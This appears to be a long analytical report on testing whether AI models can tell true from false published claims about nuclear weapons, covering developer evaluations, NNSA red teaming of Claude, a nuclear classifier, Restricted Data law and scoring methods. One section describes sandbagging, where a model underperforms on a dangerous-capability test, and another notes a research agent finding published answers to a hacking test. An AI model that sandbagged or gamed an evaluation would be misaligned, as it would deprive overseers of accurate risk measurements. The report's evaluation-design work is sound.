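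Hecla's exams are probably closest to the third case, since a specialist writing questions for a developer would naturally choose questions with defensible answers. A score of 70% would then measure how much settled nuclear knowledge o1 had in late 2024 and how well it could apply that knowledge. A model that gets established facts wrong is unlikely to be a good judge of disputed ones, but a model could score 100% and still repeat every undetected mistake in the literature. The same is true of any question set whose answer key comes from public sources, including one written by academics.

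The exams might still have measured a little of models' ability to sort reliable claims from erroneous ones. Some of the wrong options may be real misconceptions from the literature, which a model had to reject to get the point. Some of the questions on tacit knowledge may have answers that Hecla knew from experience, where the published accounts were vague or wrong. OpenAI hasn't published the questions, so outsiders can't check either possibility.

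One of the biology tests in the same card comes closer to testing whether a model can tell reliable claims from erroneous ones. OpenAI adapted 108 questions based on published laboratory procedures, each with a serious error added. The model was told what went wrong when a scientist followed the faulty version and had to explain how to fix it. To do well, a model has to treat part of the text it is given as wrong. OpenAI's best system in early 2025 scored 28%, while the median among 19 PhD scientists was 42%. The same system scored 74% on Hecla's harder exam. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the biology test required written answers and Hecla's exam was multiple choice, but they are a reason not to treat a good exam score as evidence that a model can find mistakes. The biologists could write an answer key because people have carried out these procedures and know how they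 should go.

### Later OpenAI models

By April 2025, OpenAI had given Hecla's exams to two more systems, deep research and GPT-4.5. Deep research, a research agent, scored 74% on the 87 questions with web access, according to OpenAI's card for it. That is about three more correct answers than o1, a difference that could easily be luck. Deep research scored 77% on the 222 questions, about 3% better than o1, according to OpenAI's card for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 did about as well on that exam as o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

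Web search helped less than might be expected because Hecla's questions aren't online. Deep research could look up background but not the answers themselves. In a hacking test described in the same card, deep research often found published solutions, and when OpenAI discarded those attempts, the success rate on professional-level challenges fell from 29.6% to 17.7%. Keeping the nuclear questions private prevented that kind of cheating, but it also means that nobody outside OpenAI can check the answer key for mistakes, for example by looking for questions on which several different models choose the same "wrong" option.

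Both cards repeat that OpenAI had no classified information and that this limited its conclusions. They also give reasons to think the risk was low regardless of the models' knowledge. Governments tightly control fissile material and the equipment for making it, and both are expensive and hard to hide. This is a good argument that weapons are hard to build, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether a model's claims about them are true.

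On 15 April 2025, OpenAI changed how it classifies risks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself as tracked categories, for which OpenAI has mature tests and ongoing safeguards. It lists nuclear and radiological risk as a research category, meaning that it could cause severe harm but didn't yet meet the criteria for tracking. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

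OpenAI didn't say in the announcement which criteria nuclear risk failed. Measurability is an obvious candidate, since OpenAI had said in three system cards that it couldn't test some of the relevant steps. "Net new" is another, because states and terrorists could pursue nuclear weapons before chatbots existed. The change put nuclear risk in a research category without established tests. It doesn't show that OpenAI stopped testing nuclear knowledge, because the company said it was still working on threat models and better tests for the research categories.

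### xAI's decision not to test

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, was more direct. "We do not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities," it wrote in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). It gave two main reasons for expecting little danger. Government agencies restrict the relevant information, so models are less likely to train on it and repeat it. The raw materials for a nuclear weapon are also hard to get because governments monitor and control them. As a further precaution, xAI instructs the model to refuse requests for help with such weapons.

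xAI's reason about materials is stronger than its reason about information. The latter is partly right, since a model can't learn from a document that has never become public. But legal restrictions don't remove facts from the web, as the case of the B-53 bomb's yield showed. xAI's argument also leaves out the possibility that a model could work out which public claims are true, which xAI didn't test.

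xAI did test Grok 4's knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity with a public question set called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Despite its name, this set has no nuclear section. Its 3,668 questions cover only those three fields, so a developer who relies on it will learn nothing about a model's nuclear knowledge.

### Testers who know the secrets

Unlike OpenAI, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for American warheads, has access to the secret record. In April 2024 it began working with Anthropic to find out whether Anthropic's Claude models could contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff then spent a year red teaming the models in a secure environment, which meant deliberately trying to get them to give dangerous answers.

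Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* made the work public in November 2024. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, told Axios that the agency's expertise made it "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation". The month before, President Biden had issued a memorandum calling for classified safety tests of AI, with a role for the Energy Department.

NNSA's testing of Claude probably came closer than anything OpenAI did to measuring whether a model can tell reliable claims from erroneous ones. To decide whether an answer reveals sensitive information, testers have to consider whether it is accurate, because a wrong description of a warhead reveals very little. They could also have asked Claude about claims on which published accounts conflict and compared its answers with the record. Anthropic's account doesn't mention such a comparison or give any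 scores from the year of red teaming. If anyone has measured how well Claude distinguishes reliable nuclear claims from erroneous ones, the result may well be classified.

The classified setting also limits what outsiders can conclude from Claude staying on the market. The testers may have found that Claude had no worrying information, that it had some that Anthropic could block, or that it mixed true and false claims in a way that helped nobody. Readers of the public announcements can't tell which they found.

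### The nuclear classifier

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, a program that labels text, much as a spam filter labels email. It labels conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects as either potentially harmful or benign.

NNSA drew on its red teaming to write a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a level of secrecy low enough to share with Anthropic, whose staff turned it into a classifier. Because Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations and NNSA couldn't share all its secret information, Anthropic generated artificial prompts of both kinds and ran them through the classifier. It sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic made changes in response and repeated the process.

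FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported that the classifier was tested on more than 300 prompts. It caught 94.8% of the harmful ones, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the classifier labelled the other 5.2% of harmful conversations as benign.

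Anthropic didn't state what share of the test prompts were harmful, but it can be calculated from the error rates. All the mistakes were missed harmful prompts. They made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of the whole set, so harmful prompts were about 73% of the set (3.8/5.2). With 300 prompts, that would be roughly 220 harmful and 80 benign.

Eighty benign prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 50 would still have a 20% chance of flagging none of 80 (0.98⁸⁰ ≈ 0.20). That error rate matters in real use because harmful conversations are a much smaller share of the total than in the test set. Suppose 100,000 people have harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and 20 have harmful ones. The classifier would flag 2,000 of the harmless conversations and about 19 of the harmful ones, so fewer than one flag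 in 100 would be correct.

Anthropic found false alarms when it began running the classifier on a share of real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some users who were only discussing current affairs. A second system, which reviews and summarises flagged conversations in groups, correctly classed these as harmless. The classifier also flagged test prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic concluded that the classifier works well in practice but gave no error rates for real use.

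### What 96% accuracy refers to

The 96% figure is the share of artificial conversations that the classifier labelled the way Anthropic and NNSA intended. It doesn't measure how often Claude is right about nuclear weapons, or whether the classifier can detect false claims.

A conversation can be worrying whether or not anything in it is true. A good classifier should presumably flag a sincere request for help making a bomb out of red mercury, although the substance doesn't exist. It should let a conversation pass if Claude gives a student the wrong half-life for plutonium-239. A classifier trained on such examples learns what people with dangerous aims tend to ask about, and can do so without learning any answers.

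The classifier could still have picked up some hints about which claims are correct. If the indicators reflected more concern about one published account than another, someone might guess that the first was closer to the truth. The no-comment policy requires NNSA to avoid that kind of disclosure. Since NNSA prepared the list for people at a private company, it presumably kept the indicators general enough not to endorse particular claims, which would have limited what the classifier could learn from them about accuracy.

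### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of the AI industry, has a background in nuclear safety. She called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and "security theater", according to the institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon*. She argued that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, there is nothing for the classifier to protect.

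Her premise is reasonable. Nobody has shown that Anthropic trained Claude on classified documents, and a model can't recite a document it was never given. A company can also make its product sound impressive by announcing that it needs protection against nuclear misuse. Without results from the red teaming, the public can't check whether the classifier prevents anything.

But the conclusion also assumes that a model trained on public text can't produce anything sensitive. If a model could pick out the true but unconfirmed claims in the open literature, perhaps by combining known physics with scattered documents, it would give a user something that neither a search engine nor any single source provides. A classifier would then have a purpose even though Claude had never seen a secret document. If models can't do this, Khlaaf is largely right about secrets, though the classifier might still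 help spot people with dangerous intentions.

The dispute over the classifier therefore depends in part on how well models can tell reliable claims from erroneous ones, which neither side has measured in public. In its announcement, Anthropic argues instead that the physics behind reactors can also be used to develop weapons and that models are becoming more capable. That is a reason to test whether models can tell the claims apart, but the classifier's score on artificial conversations is no evidence that Claude can.

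### The order of February 2026

A dispute unrelated to the quality of the tests disrupted the partnership. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude without limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In late February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with the company's technology, then gave them six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain.

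A week later, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported an NNSA spokesperson's statement that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. The spokesperson didn't say whether NNSA had stopped testing Claude. The six months would have ended in late August 2026, but an order to phase out a product doesn't necessarily bar government experts from examining it for danger, so the present state of the joint testing is uncertain.

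The order had no obvious effect on the classifier itself, which Anthropic runs on its own systems. But without NNSA, Anthropic would have no one to update the list of indicators or check new test prompts against secret knowledge. Anthropic had also planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other companies could work with NNSA in the same way. Those companies remained free to do so, because the order named only Anthropic.

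### Anthropic's system cards in 2026

Anthropic's public reports gave nuclear risk less prominence during 2026. In February, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 still had a heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 had no nuclear heading in its table of contents, and its weapons thresholds covered only chemical and biological weapons. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Opus 5 before its release, but the headings for its work are about cybersecurity and the model's general behaviour. The summaries that Anthropic (2026) published on 2 October for two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, also give weapons results only for chemistry and biology.

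The timing is weak evidence that this change is connected to the February order. Anthropic may have regrouped its risk categories, as OpenAI had done a year earlier. The missing heading also doesn't prove that nobody tested a model on nuclear questions, particularly since the results might be too sensitive to publish.

The 2026 reports contain general findings on honesty that are relevant to nuclear questions. Anthropic found what it called a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 answered confidently while unsure. The model also made up facts slightly more often than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, though it was more accurate overall. Someone who asks such a model about an old warhead therefore can't safely treat a confident tone as a sign of good evidence.

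Anthropic asked Sonnet 5.5 factual questions on 41 subjects, without letting it look anything up, and marked each answer as right, wrong or declined. Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than the earlier Sonnet 5, but also slightly more wrong ones. On a score that weighed right answers against wrong ones, it did better than Sonnet 5 but worse than the other Claude models in the comparison. Unlike most exams, this scoring doesn't reward guessing, so it is a better test of whether a model says when it doesn't know. But Anthropic could mark an answer wrong only if it already had the right one.

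## How sorting could be tested, and what a test would disclose

A test of sorting needs the right answers to questions on which published accounts disagree. For nuclear weapons, an examiner could wait for the government to release the answers or ask people with clearances to write a secret answer key. The examiner could also use a harmless subject instead, as long as its insiders are just as quiet and its outsiders copy one another just as freely.

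### Claims that official releases have settled

The simplest method is to collect claims that writers disagreed about while the truth was secret, and mark models against what the government later released. There is a fair amount to choose from, because under the Code of Federal Regulations, officials presume that the date, place and approximate yield of US nuclear tests are unclassified, as are the kinds of waste that weapons plants produce. There are exceptions, so the examiner would need an actual release for each claim.

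The false claims should come from the literature too. If the examiner made up wrong dates, a model could reject them just because they did not appear in its training data.

Most models' training text already includes the official answer. A model that gives the US stockpile in September 2009 as 5,113 warheads may be drawing on a sound assessment of earlier estimates or just reproducing the Pentagon's fact sheet. Deleting the fact sheet from the training text wouldn't help much, since newspapers and encyclopaedias have repeated the number. An examiner could use an old model whose training ended before the Pentagon released the figure, with web search switched off, but the test would measure only that model's ability.

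A cleaner test would question the models before the release. The examiner would ask today's models about a long list of disputed claims, store the dated answers, and mark each one if the government later settles the claim. The document that settles a claim could not be in the models' training data, because it would not have been published yet. But this could take years. The Pentagon withheld its stockpile figures from 2010 until 2014, and the examiner cannot know which claims the next release will cover.

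Neither method corrects for the government's preference for releasing totals and dates. A model could do well on those, as outsiders did in estimating the size of the stockpile, and badly on claims about how a component worked. The answer key may also have gaps, as the official record of nuclear tests did until 1993.

### A key that only cleared people can see

Scientists at the weapons laboratories could grade a model on claims whose accuracy is still secret. This is the only direct test of the ability that worries people who work against the spread of nuclear weapons.

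The US government has planned for part of such a test. In his October 2024 *Memorandum on Advancing the United States*, President Biden told the Energy Department to seek, within 120 days, the ability to test AI models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks. The plan covered classified and unclassified tests, some of them using Restricted Data, and automated evaluations that the department would keep up to date. The instruction was about risk in general, and the department could have followed it without measuring sorting. But a sealed key would be more or less an automated set of questions with answers from the secret record.

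Because the answer key can't leave the laboratory, the model has to be tested there, which is feasible. Axios reported that the government tested Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model.

The list of questions would have to stay secret as well. If the laboratory chose 200 claims because the truth about each is secret, the list would point to secrets just as a folder of selected public documents does.

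Outsiders couldn't check such a key for mistakes or repeat the test. Two laboratories could write keys separately and compare them, which would catch slips but not shared misunderstandings. American laboratories also know best what American engineers did, and may have only intelligence reports on another country's warhead. Before marking any claims, the laboratories would have to decide whether "true" means historically correct or technically workable. Historians care about the first, while people trying to stop the spread of weapons have more reason to care about the second.

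### Rumours about phones

Claims about unreleased phones could be a harmless substitute for claims about nuclear weapons. Employees sign nondisclosure agreements, bloggers draw conclusions from blurry photographs and copy one another, and the manufacturer says nothing. Once the phone launches, anyone can check the claims. One launch could settle dozens of them, and there are new launches every year, so examiners can always find answers that are in no model's training data. They could also publish every question and trace which websites had copied which. This could show when a model had accepted a false rumour because 40 sites repeated it.

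But a secret about a phone lasts for months rather than decades. Reviews after each launch show which bloggers were right, so a model later trained on those reviews has good evidence for judging the same bloggers' next claims. Writers on secret weapon components are not publicly checked in this way, so a test on phones would probably overstate how well models sort claims about warheads. Explanations of famous stage illusions are a closer match in one respect, because magicians may keep a method secret for life, but far fewer of these explanations than phone rumors can ever be checked against a reliable answer.

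A laboratory could check how well the harmless phone test predicts results on the secret list. It would give both lists to, say, ten models and publish only how closely the two rankings of the models agreed. If they agreed well, other researchers could use the phone test in place of the secret one. No comparison of this kind seems to have been published.

### Scoring 200 claims

Wherever the key comes from, the scoring works in the same way. Take an invented list of 200 claims about Valdorian bombs, of which 120 are true. The model sees one claim at a time and either accepts or rejects it. It accepts 90% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones:

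| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| False claims | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| All claims | 132 | 68 | 200 |

Of the 132 claims the model accepts, 108 (82%) are true. A model that accepted every claim on the list would score 60%, the share of the list that is true.

The 82% depends heavily on how many of the listed claims are true. If only 80 of the 200 were true, the same model would accept 72 true claims and 36 false ones, and the share would fall to 67%. If only 20 were true, it would accept 18 true claims and 54 false ones, so three-quarters of what it accepted would be wrong. The model is equally good at sorting in all three cases. It accepts true claims three times as often as false ones, so its acceptance triples the odds that a claim is true, whatever the starting odds. On the original list, the odds rise from 3:2 to 9:2, which is 82%.

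Nobody without access to secret records knows what share of the disputed claims about real weapons is true, so a user who reads that a model scored 82% on a test can't conclude that its next answer has an 82% chance of being right.

Examiners can avoid this problem with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), from signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar. Imagine that the model privately gives every claim a plausibility score. The scores of the true claims form a bell curve, and those of the false claims form another of the same width, lower down the scale. The model accepts any claim that scores above a cut-off. d′ is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, the usual unit for the width of a bell curve. The examiner can't see the scores but can work out the distance from the two acceptance rates:

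d′ = *z*(0.90) − *z*(0.30) ≈ 1.28 − (−0.52) ≈ 1.8

*z*(0.90) is 1.28 because 90% of a bell curve lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. A model's d′ is 0 if it accepts true and false claims at the same rate, and negative if it accepts false claims at a higher rate.

A more cautious model might accept only 70% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. Its d′ is also 1.8. From the original list it would accept 84 true claims and 8 false ones, so 91% of the claims it accepted would be true. It is no better than the first model at telling true claims from false ones, but its cut-off is higher, so it misses more of the true ones.

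Even a high d′ may not reflect much judgement. A simple program that accepts whichever version of a claim appears on the most web pages might accept 100 of the 120 true claims and 20 of the 80 false ones, which would give it a d′ of about 1.6. With a list this short, luck could easily move the model's 1.8 up or down by 0.4, so the test wouldn't show that the model did any better than counting pages. The examiner would learn more from the 40 claims that page-counting gets wrong, the 20 true ones it rejects and the 20 false ones it accepts. A longer list of such claims would test sorting much better.

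### Refusals and deliberate failure

A chatbot asked about a claim may accept it, reject it, say it can't tell, or refuse to discuss the subject. "I can't tell" is a judgement about the evidence, and often a good one when the claim is disputed. A refusal mainly reflects what the developer allows.

Examiners who count refusals as rejections will underestimate the model. Suppose it refuses to discuss a quarter of the claims, 30 true and 20 false, and judges the rest as well as before. It accepts 81 of the 90 remaining true claims and 18 of the 60 remaining false ones, so its d′ on the claims it answers is still 1.8. If the examiner counts the refusals as rejections, the model has accepted 81 of 120 true claims and 18 of 80 false ones, and d′ falls to 1.2. Anyone who got around the refusals would then have a more capable model than the test suggested.

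Leaving out refusals can also mislead, because if the model refuses mostly the hardest claims, its score on the rest will overstate its ability. The examiner should report the number of refusals with the score and, if the developer agrees, repeat the test on a version without refusal training, as OpenAI did when experts tested o1.

Deliberate failure, which researchers call sandbagging, is harder to detect. A developer might train a model to do badly on weapons questions to get a lower risk rating, or the model might recognise the test and underperform without anyone having intended it. If the model in the example decided half the claims by coin toss and judged the rest as well as it could, it would accept 70% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones. Its d′ would be 0.8, so it would look like a model that was trying but judged claims poorly. Reversing every answer would be easier to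 detect, because the model would score −1.8, and it could do that reliably only if it could tell the claims apart.

An examiner could compare the result with the model's score on a harmless list. A large gap would be suspicious, though the model might really know less about bombs than about phones. The examiner could also train the model briefly on the answers to 20 of the 200 claims and test it on the rest. So few answers are unlikely to teach it to sort the other claims, so a sudden jump in its score would suggest that it already had the ability. If the answer key is secret, though, the retrained model's weights would contain secrets, and the model could never leave the laboratory.

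### What the scores would reveal

Developers would want to know which claims their model got wrong, but if the key were sealed, the laboratory couldn't tell them. When the only possible answers are "true" and "false", telling a developer that the model wrongly rejected claim 57 confirms that claim 57 is true, which the no-comment policy forbids.

The laboratory could publish only aggregate scores, and even those could reveal the answers. In the example, the model judged 164 of the 200 claims correctly. If a developer who had the questions could change one answer and resubmit the list, a new total of 165 would show that the changed answer was right. After 200 rounds, the developer would have the whole key. The laboratory would therefore have to keep the questions secret, run the test once, and round the result. It should also avoid separate scores for small groups of claims, since full marks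 on a group of five would confirm all five answers to anyone who knew which claims were in it.

Even a single overall score discloses some information if the public can use the model. Once the laboratory announces that a chatbot accepts 90% of true weapons claims and 30% of false ones, a foreign programme with five incompatible accounts of the same component can ask the chatbot about each. The laboratory has told the programme how much weight to give the chatbot's answers, even though it hasn't confirmed any of the accounts. This hardly matters if the model's d′ is near zero, but a model with a very high d′ would become a good substitute for the answer key.

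It would be safer for the laboratory to decide how to publish the results before any test, for example as an average over several unnamed models, and to keep to that decision whatever the results. Otherwise it might be tempted to publish only low scores, and readers would soon infer that the unpublished scores were high. The public would learn from such an average roughly how well models sort claims, but not whether to trust a particular model.

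### Refusals that give something away

The Department of Energy's bulletin GEN-16 warns employees about the same problem. If an official answers nine questions about old warheads and says "no comment" to the tenth, the listener can guess that the tenth touched on a secret. The bulletin therefore recommends refusing to discuss whole subjects, so that any question about yields or stockpile locations gets a reply such as "We do not comment on this type of information."

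A chatbot's refusals could reveal secrets in the same way, but only if they depend on which claims are true or secret. Suppose a chatbot refuses to discuss 48 of the 120 true claims and 8 of the 80 false ones. Then 48 of its 56 refusals, or 86%, concern true claims, and a user can learn more from a refusal than from an answer. If it refuses a quarter of each, as in the earlier example, its refusals reveal nothing about whether a claim is true.

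A model that learned about weapons only from public text, and about refusing only from a developer without clearances, will mostly respond to alarming words and topics. Its refusals are unlikely to reveal which claims are reliable unless the model is itself good at sorting. Anthropic's nuclear classifier might have picked up hints from NNSA's indicators, so its refusals could reveal more. Nobody has published evidence that they do, and an indicator such as an interest in acquiring material would apply equally whichever published account a prompt mentioned. But the people who compile such indicators would do well to test for this leak before a classifier goes into use.

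Refusing everything on a subject would remove the pattern, but it would also stop a chatbot from giving the yield of the B-53, public since 2014, or explaining that red mercury is a hoax. Officials can make exceptions for points they know are unclassified, though each exception makes their remaining refusals slightly more informative. A chatbot could instead say that published accounts of a disputed component differ and none is confirmed, using the same words whichever account the user mentioned.

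### The government against *The Progressive*

In 1979 the US government had to choose between staying silent and commenting on a magazine article about how the hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written it for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. On 27 February the managing editor, Samuel Day, sent the Department of Energy a copy and asked it to verify the technical accuracy. District Judge Warren (1979) recounts what happened next in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*.

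The department's general counsel telephoned the magazine on 1 March and said that the article contained Restricted Data, although the department could have declined to comment. The next day another official offered to help rewrite the secret passages so that the rest could appear. The magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish the article in full unless a court stopped it, and the government sued on 8 March.

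The government's lawyers argued that the article contained unpublished material, and that combining public information could make it dangerous. The defence answered that any diligent reader could find the same information, and that the public needed it to debate nuclear policy. Judge Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists, but he thought it might save a medium-sized country some time by keeping it out of "blind alleys". He reasoned that a later court could correct a mistaken injunction, but nobody could undo a nuclear war. In late March he issued a preliminary injunction against publishing the disputed passages. As far as he knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

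By then the suit had disclosed a good deal about Morland's article, which had previously been one more outsider's account that no official had confirmed or denied. Anyone who followed the news now knew that the government considered parts of it secret and dangerous. Experts had given sworn statements about its contents, and Warren's published findings compared its accuracy with that of the rest of the public literature. A cleared employee who wrote such a comparison in the margin of the magazine would clearly violate today's no-comment policy.

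The injunction didn't last long. The government dropped the case after another newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter on the same subject, according to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025). The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dated 1 October, contains little more than the word "dismissed". The magazine printed the article in November (Parker, 2009, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*).

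The government had reasons to sue. It couldn't know that the letter would appear, and if the article could have helped another country, staying silent was also risky. But it ended up with both publication and official comment, the outcome the no-comment policy is meant to prevent.

### Can a model's inference be Restricted Data?

Morland had interviewed people who knew about weapons. A language model might arrive at a true claim about a warhead by combining public pages, none of which contains that claim. No court has decided whether such an inference by a model is Restricted Data.

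The wording of the Atomic Energy Act helps the government. Its definition of Restricted Data covers "all data" on weapon design and doesn't mention who produced them, and the Code of Federal Regulations expressly allows the Secretary of Energy to classify information that private persons generate. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson conclude that a model's output could well be Restricted Data even if the model put it together from public sources. They think the same might apply to the model itself. If a company publishes a model's weights (its internal numbers) and users can extract a secret from them, the weights may have been Restricted Data since training put the information there. If the company keeps the weights private and filters the answers, perhaps only the outputs would be Restricted Data.

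Warren's reasoning supports them. He wrote that even if some of Morland's information was public, Morland needed expertise to tell relevant information from irrelevant and to make the right educated guesses. His example was the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the yield of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. If choosing and combining public information can create a secret, a model that sorts well might create one without having read anything secret.

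The Act restricts disclosure by people who intend to injure the United States, or who have reason to believe that the data will be used to injure it or to help a foreign nation. A company could reply that it did not know which of its model's many statements about warheads were right. Zhang and Henderson doubt that this would protect it. In their reading of the *Progressive* ruling, once Warren had found the information harmful, he more or less assumed that the magazine had reason to believe it was. AI companies have also publicly warned that their models may soon pose nuclear risks, and a prosecutor could quote those warnings.

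The main opposing argument is freedom of speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat text that someone produces with a model as that person's speech, which the First Amendment protects. Courts have also recognised a right to receive speech, which would help people who only read the output. Mark and Scher think weights probably have no such protection, because they are instructions to a machine and nobody uses them to exchange ideas. Courts presume that a prior restraint, an order forbidding publication in advance, is unconstitutional. To get one, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

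Warren found that Morland's article met that standard, but his decision doesn't bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never considered the question. Parker describes the opinion as a continuing precedent for classification decisions, and it can be one without being binding, since judges may still choose to follow it. The case against a model's inference might also be weaker than the case against an article. If a chatbot gives one account of a component a 60% chance of being right and mentions two others, it is hard to argue that the answer will surely do damage.

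The regulations also leave room for dispute. Zhang and Henderson treat a private discovery as secret from its creation. But the Code of Federal Regulations requires a written decision from the Secretary or Deputy Secretary for private work, so a company could argue that a model's output isn't secret until one of them signs. Neither may delegate the decision, and a popular model could produce new inferences much faster than two officials could read them. Officials classifying new information must also consider whether it is "readily apparent to knowledgeable observers". A company might say that an answer is readily apparent if every subscriber to a chatbot can get it by asking.

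In 1997 a Department of Energy working group proposed limiting the whole category to information that the government owns, produces or controls, which would have excluded a private model's inferences. Both sides can cite the proposal. The department's own experts evidently thought the government could manage without controlling private work, but they would have had little reason to propose the limit if the Act already contained it.

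The government seems to have the better case on the words of the Act alone, but enforcing it could reveal secrets. Mark and Scher point out that officials often handle leaks internally because a trial might expose more. To stop a company from publishing one of a model's inferences, the government would have to identify it, at least to the company and the judge. The model may have produced a dozen rival versions, and the company might not have known which one mattered until the government identified it.

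The uncertainty also affects anyone outside government who wants to test sorting on real weapons claims rather than, say, rumours about phones. University researchers might end up with a list of disputed claims that several good models all accept, and be unable to tell whether it contained Restricted Data. They could ask the Department of Energy, as Samuel Day did.

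## What good or bad sorting would change for a novice

A novice can find published claims about nuclear weapons much faster with a chatbot than with only a search engine. The chatbot may judge those claims better or worse than the novice would alone, and it will probably make the novice more confident in the answer. These effects are easy to confuse because an answer's speed and tone don't show whether the chatbot judged the claims well.

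Finding claims faster doesn't make any of them more likely to be true. It can even make choosing between them harder, since a novice who would have found one account of an old warhead in an afternoon may now find five that disagree.

Much of a model's help to novices may lie in finding the right source, judging by an experiment in biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people without biology training hard questions and computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use mid-2025 models got a little over 17% right, compared with about 5% for those who had only the internet. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times compares the odds of a right answer, not the percentages. On one task, everyone received the published paper that the task drew on, and the two groups did about equally well. The researchers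 suggest this was because nobody had to search for the key source. But they didn't give the paper to the models, and they accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions, so the result is weak evidence.

### Ten choices

Suppose a person has to settle ten questions, each with two rival answers in the literature, and each choice is independent of the others. Tossing a coin gives about a 0.1% chance of getting all ten right. If the person picks the right answer 60% of the time, the chance is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. At 82%, the share of accepted claims that were true in the invented test of 200 claims, it is 0.82¹⁰, or about 14%.

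Raising accuracy from 60% to 82% increases the average number of right answers out of ten only from 6 to 8.2, but it makes getting all ten right about 23 times as likely. Better judgement therefore matters much more to someone who needs every answer to be right than to a historian who can tolerate a couple of mistakes and correct them in the next edition.

These percentages don't measure the chance of building a weapon. The number ten is arbitrary, real disputes don't divide neatly into two answers, and both published answers to a question may be wrong. Choosing the right answers also doesn't provide material, equipment or skill.

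The result depends heavily on the choices being independent. If all the answers came from two books, one entirely right and the other entirely wrong, the person would make only one choice, and the chance of a perfect set would be 60% for the weaker judge and 82% for the better one. If the answers fell into two such groups of five, the chances would be 36% and 67%. Linked errors make a perfect set more likely, but they shrink the advantage of better sorting from 23-fold to less than twofold. Writers on nuclear weapons often copy one another, so the calculation with ten independent choices probably exaggerates what a better judge would gain.

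The person in the example also has no chance to discover a mistake. If people can find and correct some of their wrong choices before they matter, the chances of ending up with ten right answers change as follows:

| Share of mistakes the person corrects | Starts with 50% right | Starts with 60% right | Starts with 82% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.6% | 14% |
| Half | 6% | 11% | 39% |
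| Nine in ten | 60% | 66% | 83% |

Good sorting by a model adds little for someone who catches nine mistakes in ten, because that person does fairly well even when choosing every answer by coin toss. Someone who can't catch any mistakes gains the most in proportion, but even with that help still has at least one wrong answer 86% of the time.

Confidence matters because people who feel sure tend to check less. Suppose that a novice working alone starts with 60% right and catches half of the mistakes, which gives the 11% chance of ten right answers shown in the table. A chatbot raises the starting figure to 70%, but the novice trusts it and catches only a fifth of the mistakes. The chance of ten right answers falls to about 6%, so the novice does worse with the chatbot despite starting with fewer mistakes.

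### Whether people notice a model's mistakes

In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning problems and let them consult a chatbot that sometimes gave wrong advice. They call one result "cognitive surrender", which Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes as accepting AI's answers uncritically in place of one's own reasoning. In an experiment with 359 people, those who consulted the chatbot followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*.

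PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people's accuracy fell to about 31% when a chatbot gave them wrong advice. Access to the chatbot also made them more confident, even when it misled them. People who enjoy thinking hard or are good at unfamiliar problems were less likely to follow wrong advice, while those with more general trust in technology were more likely to follow it.

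At these rates, people barely filter what a chatbot tells them. If the chatbot is right 60% of the time, about 64% of the advice they follow will be right. Someone with a strong motive might check more carefully. But a person could work through these puzzles with pencil and paper, and can't settle a disputed claim about a warhead that way.

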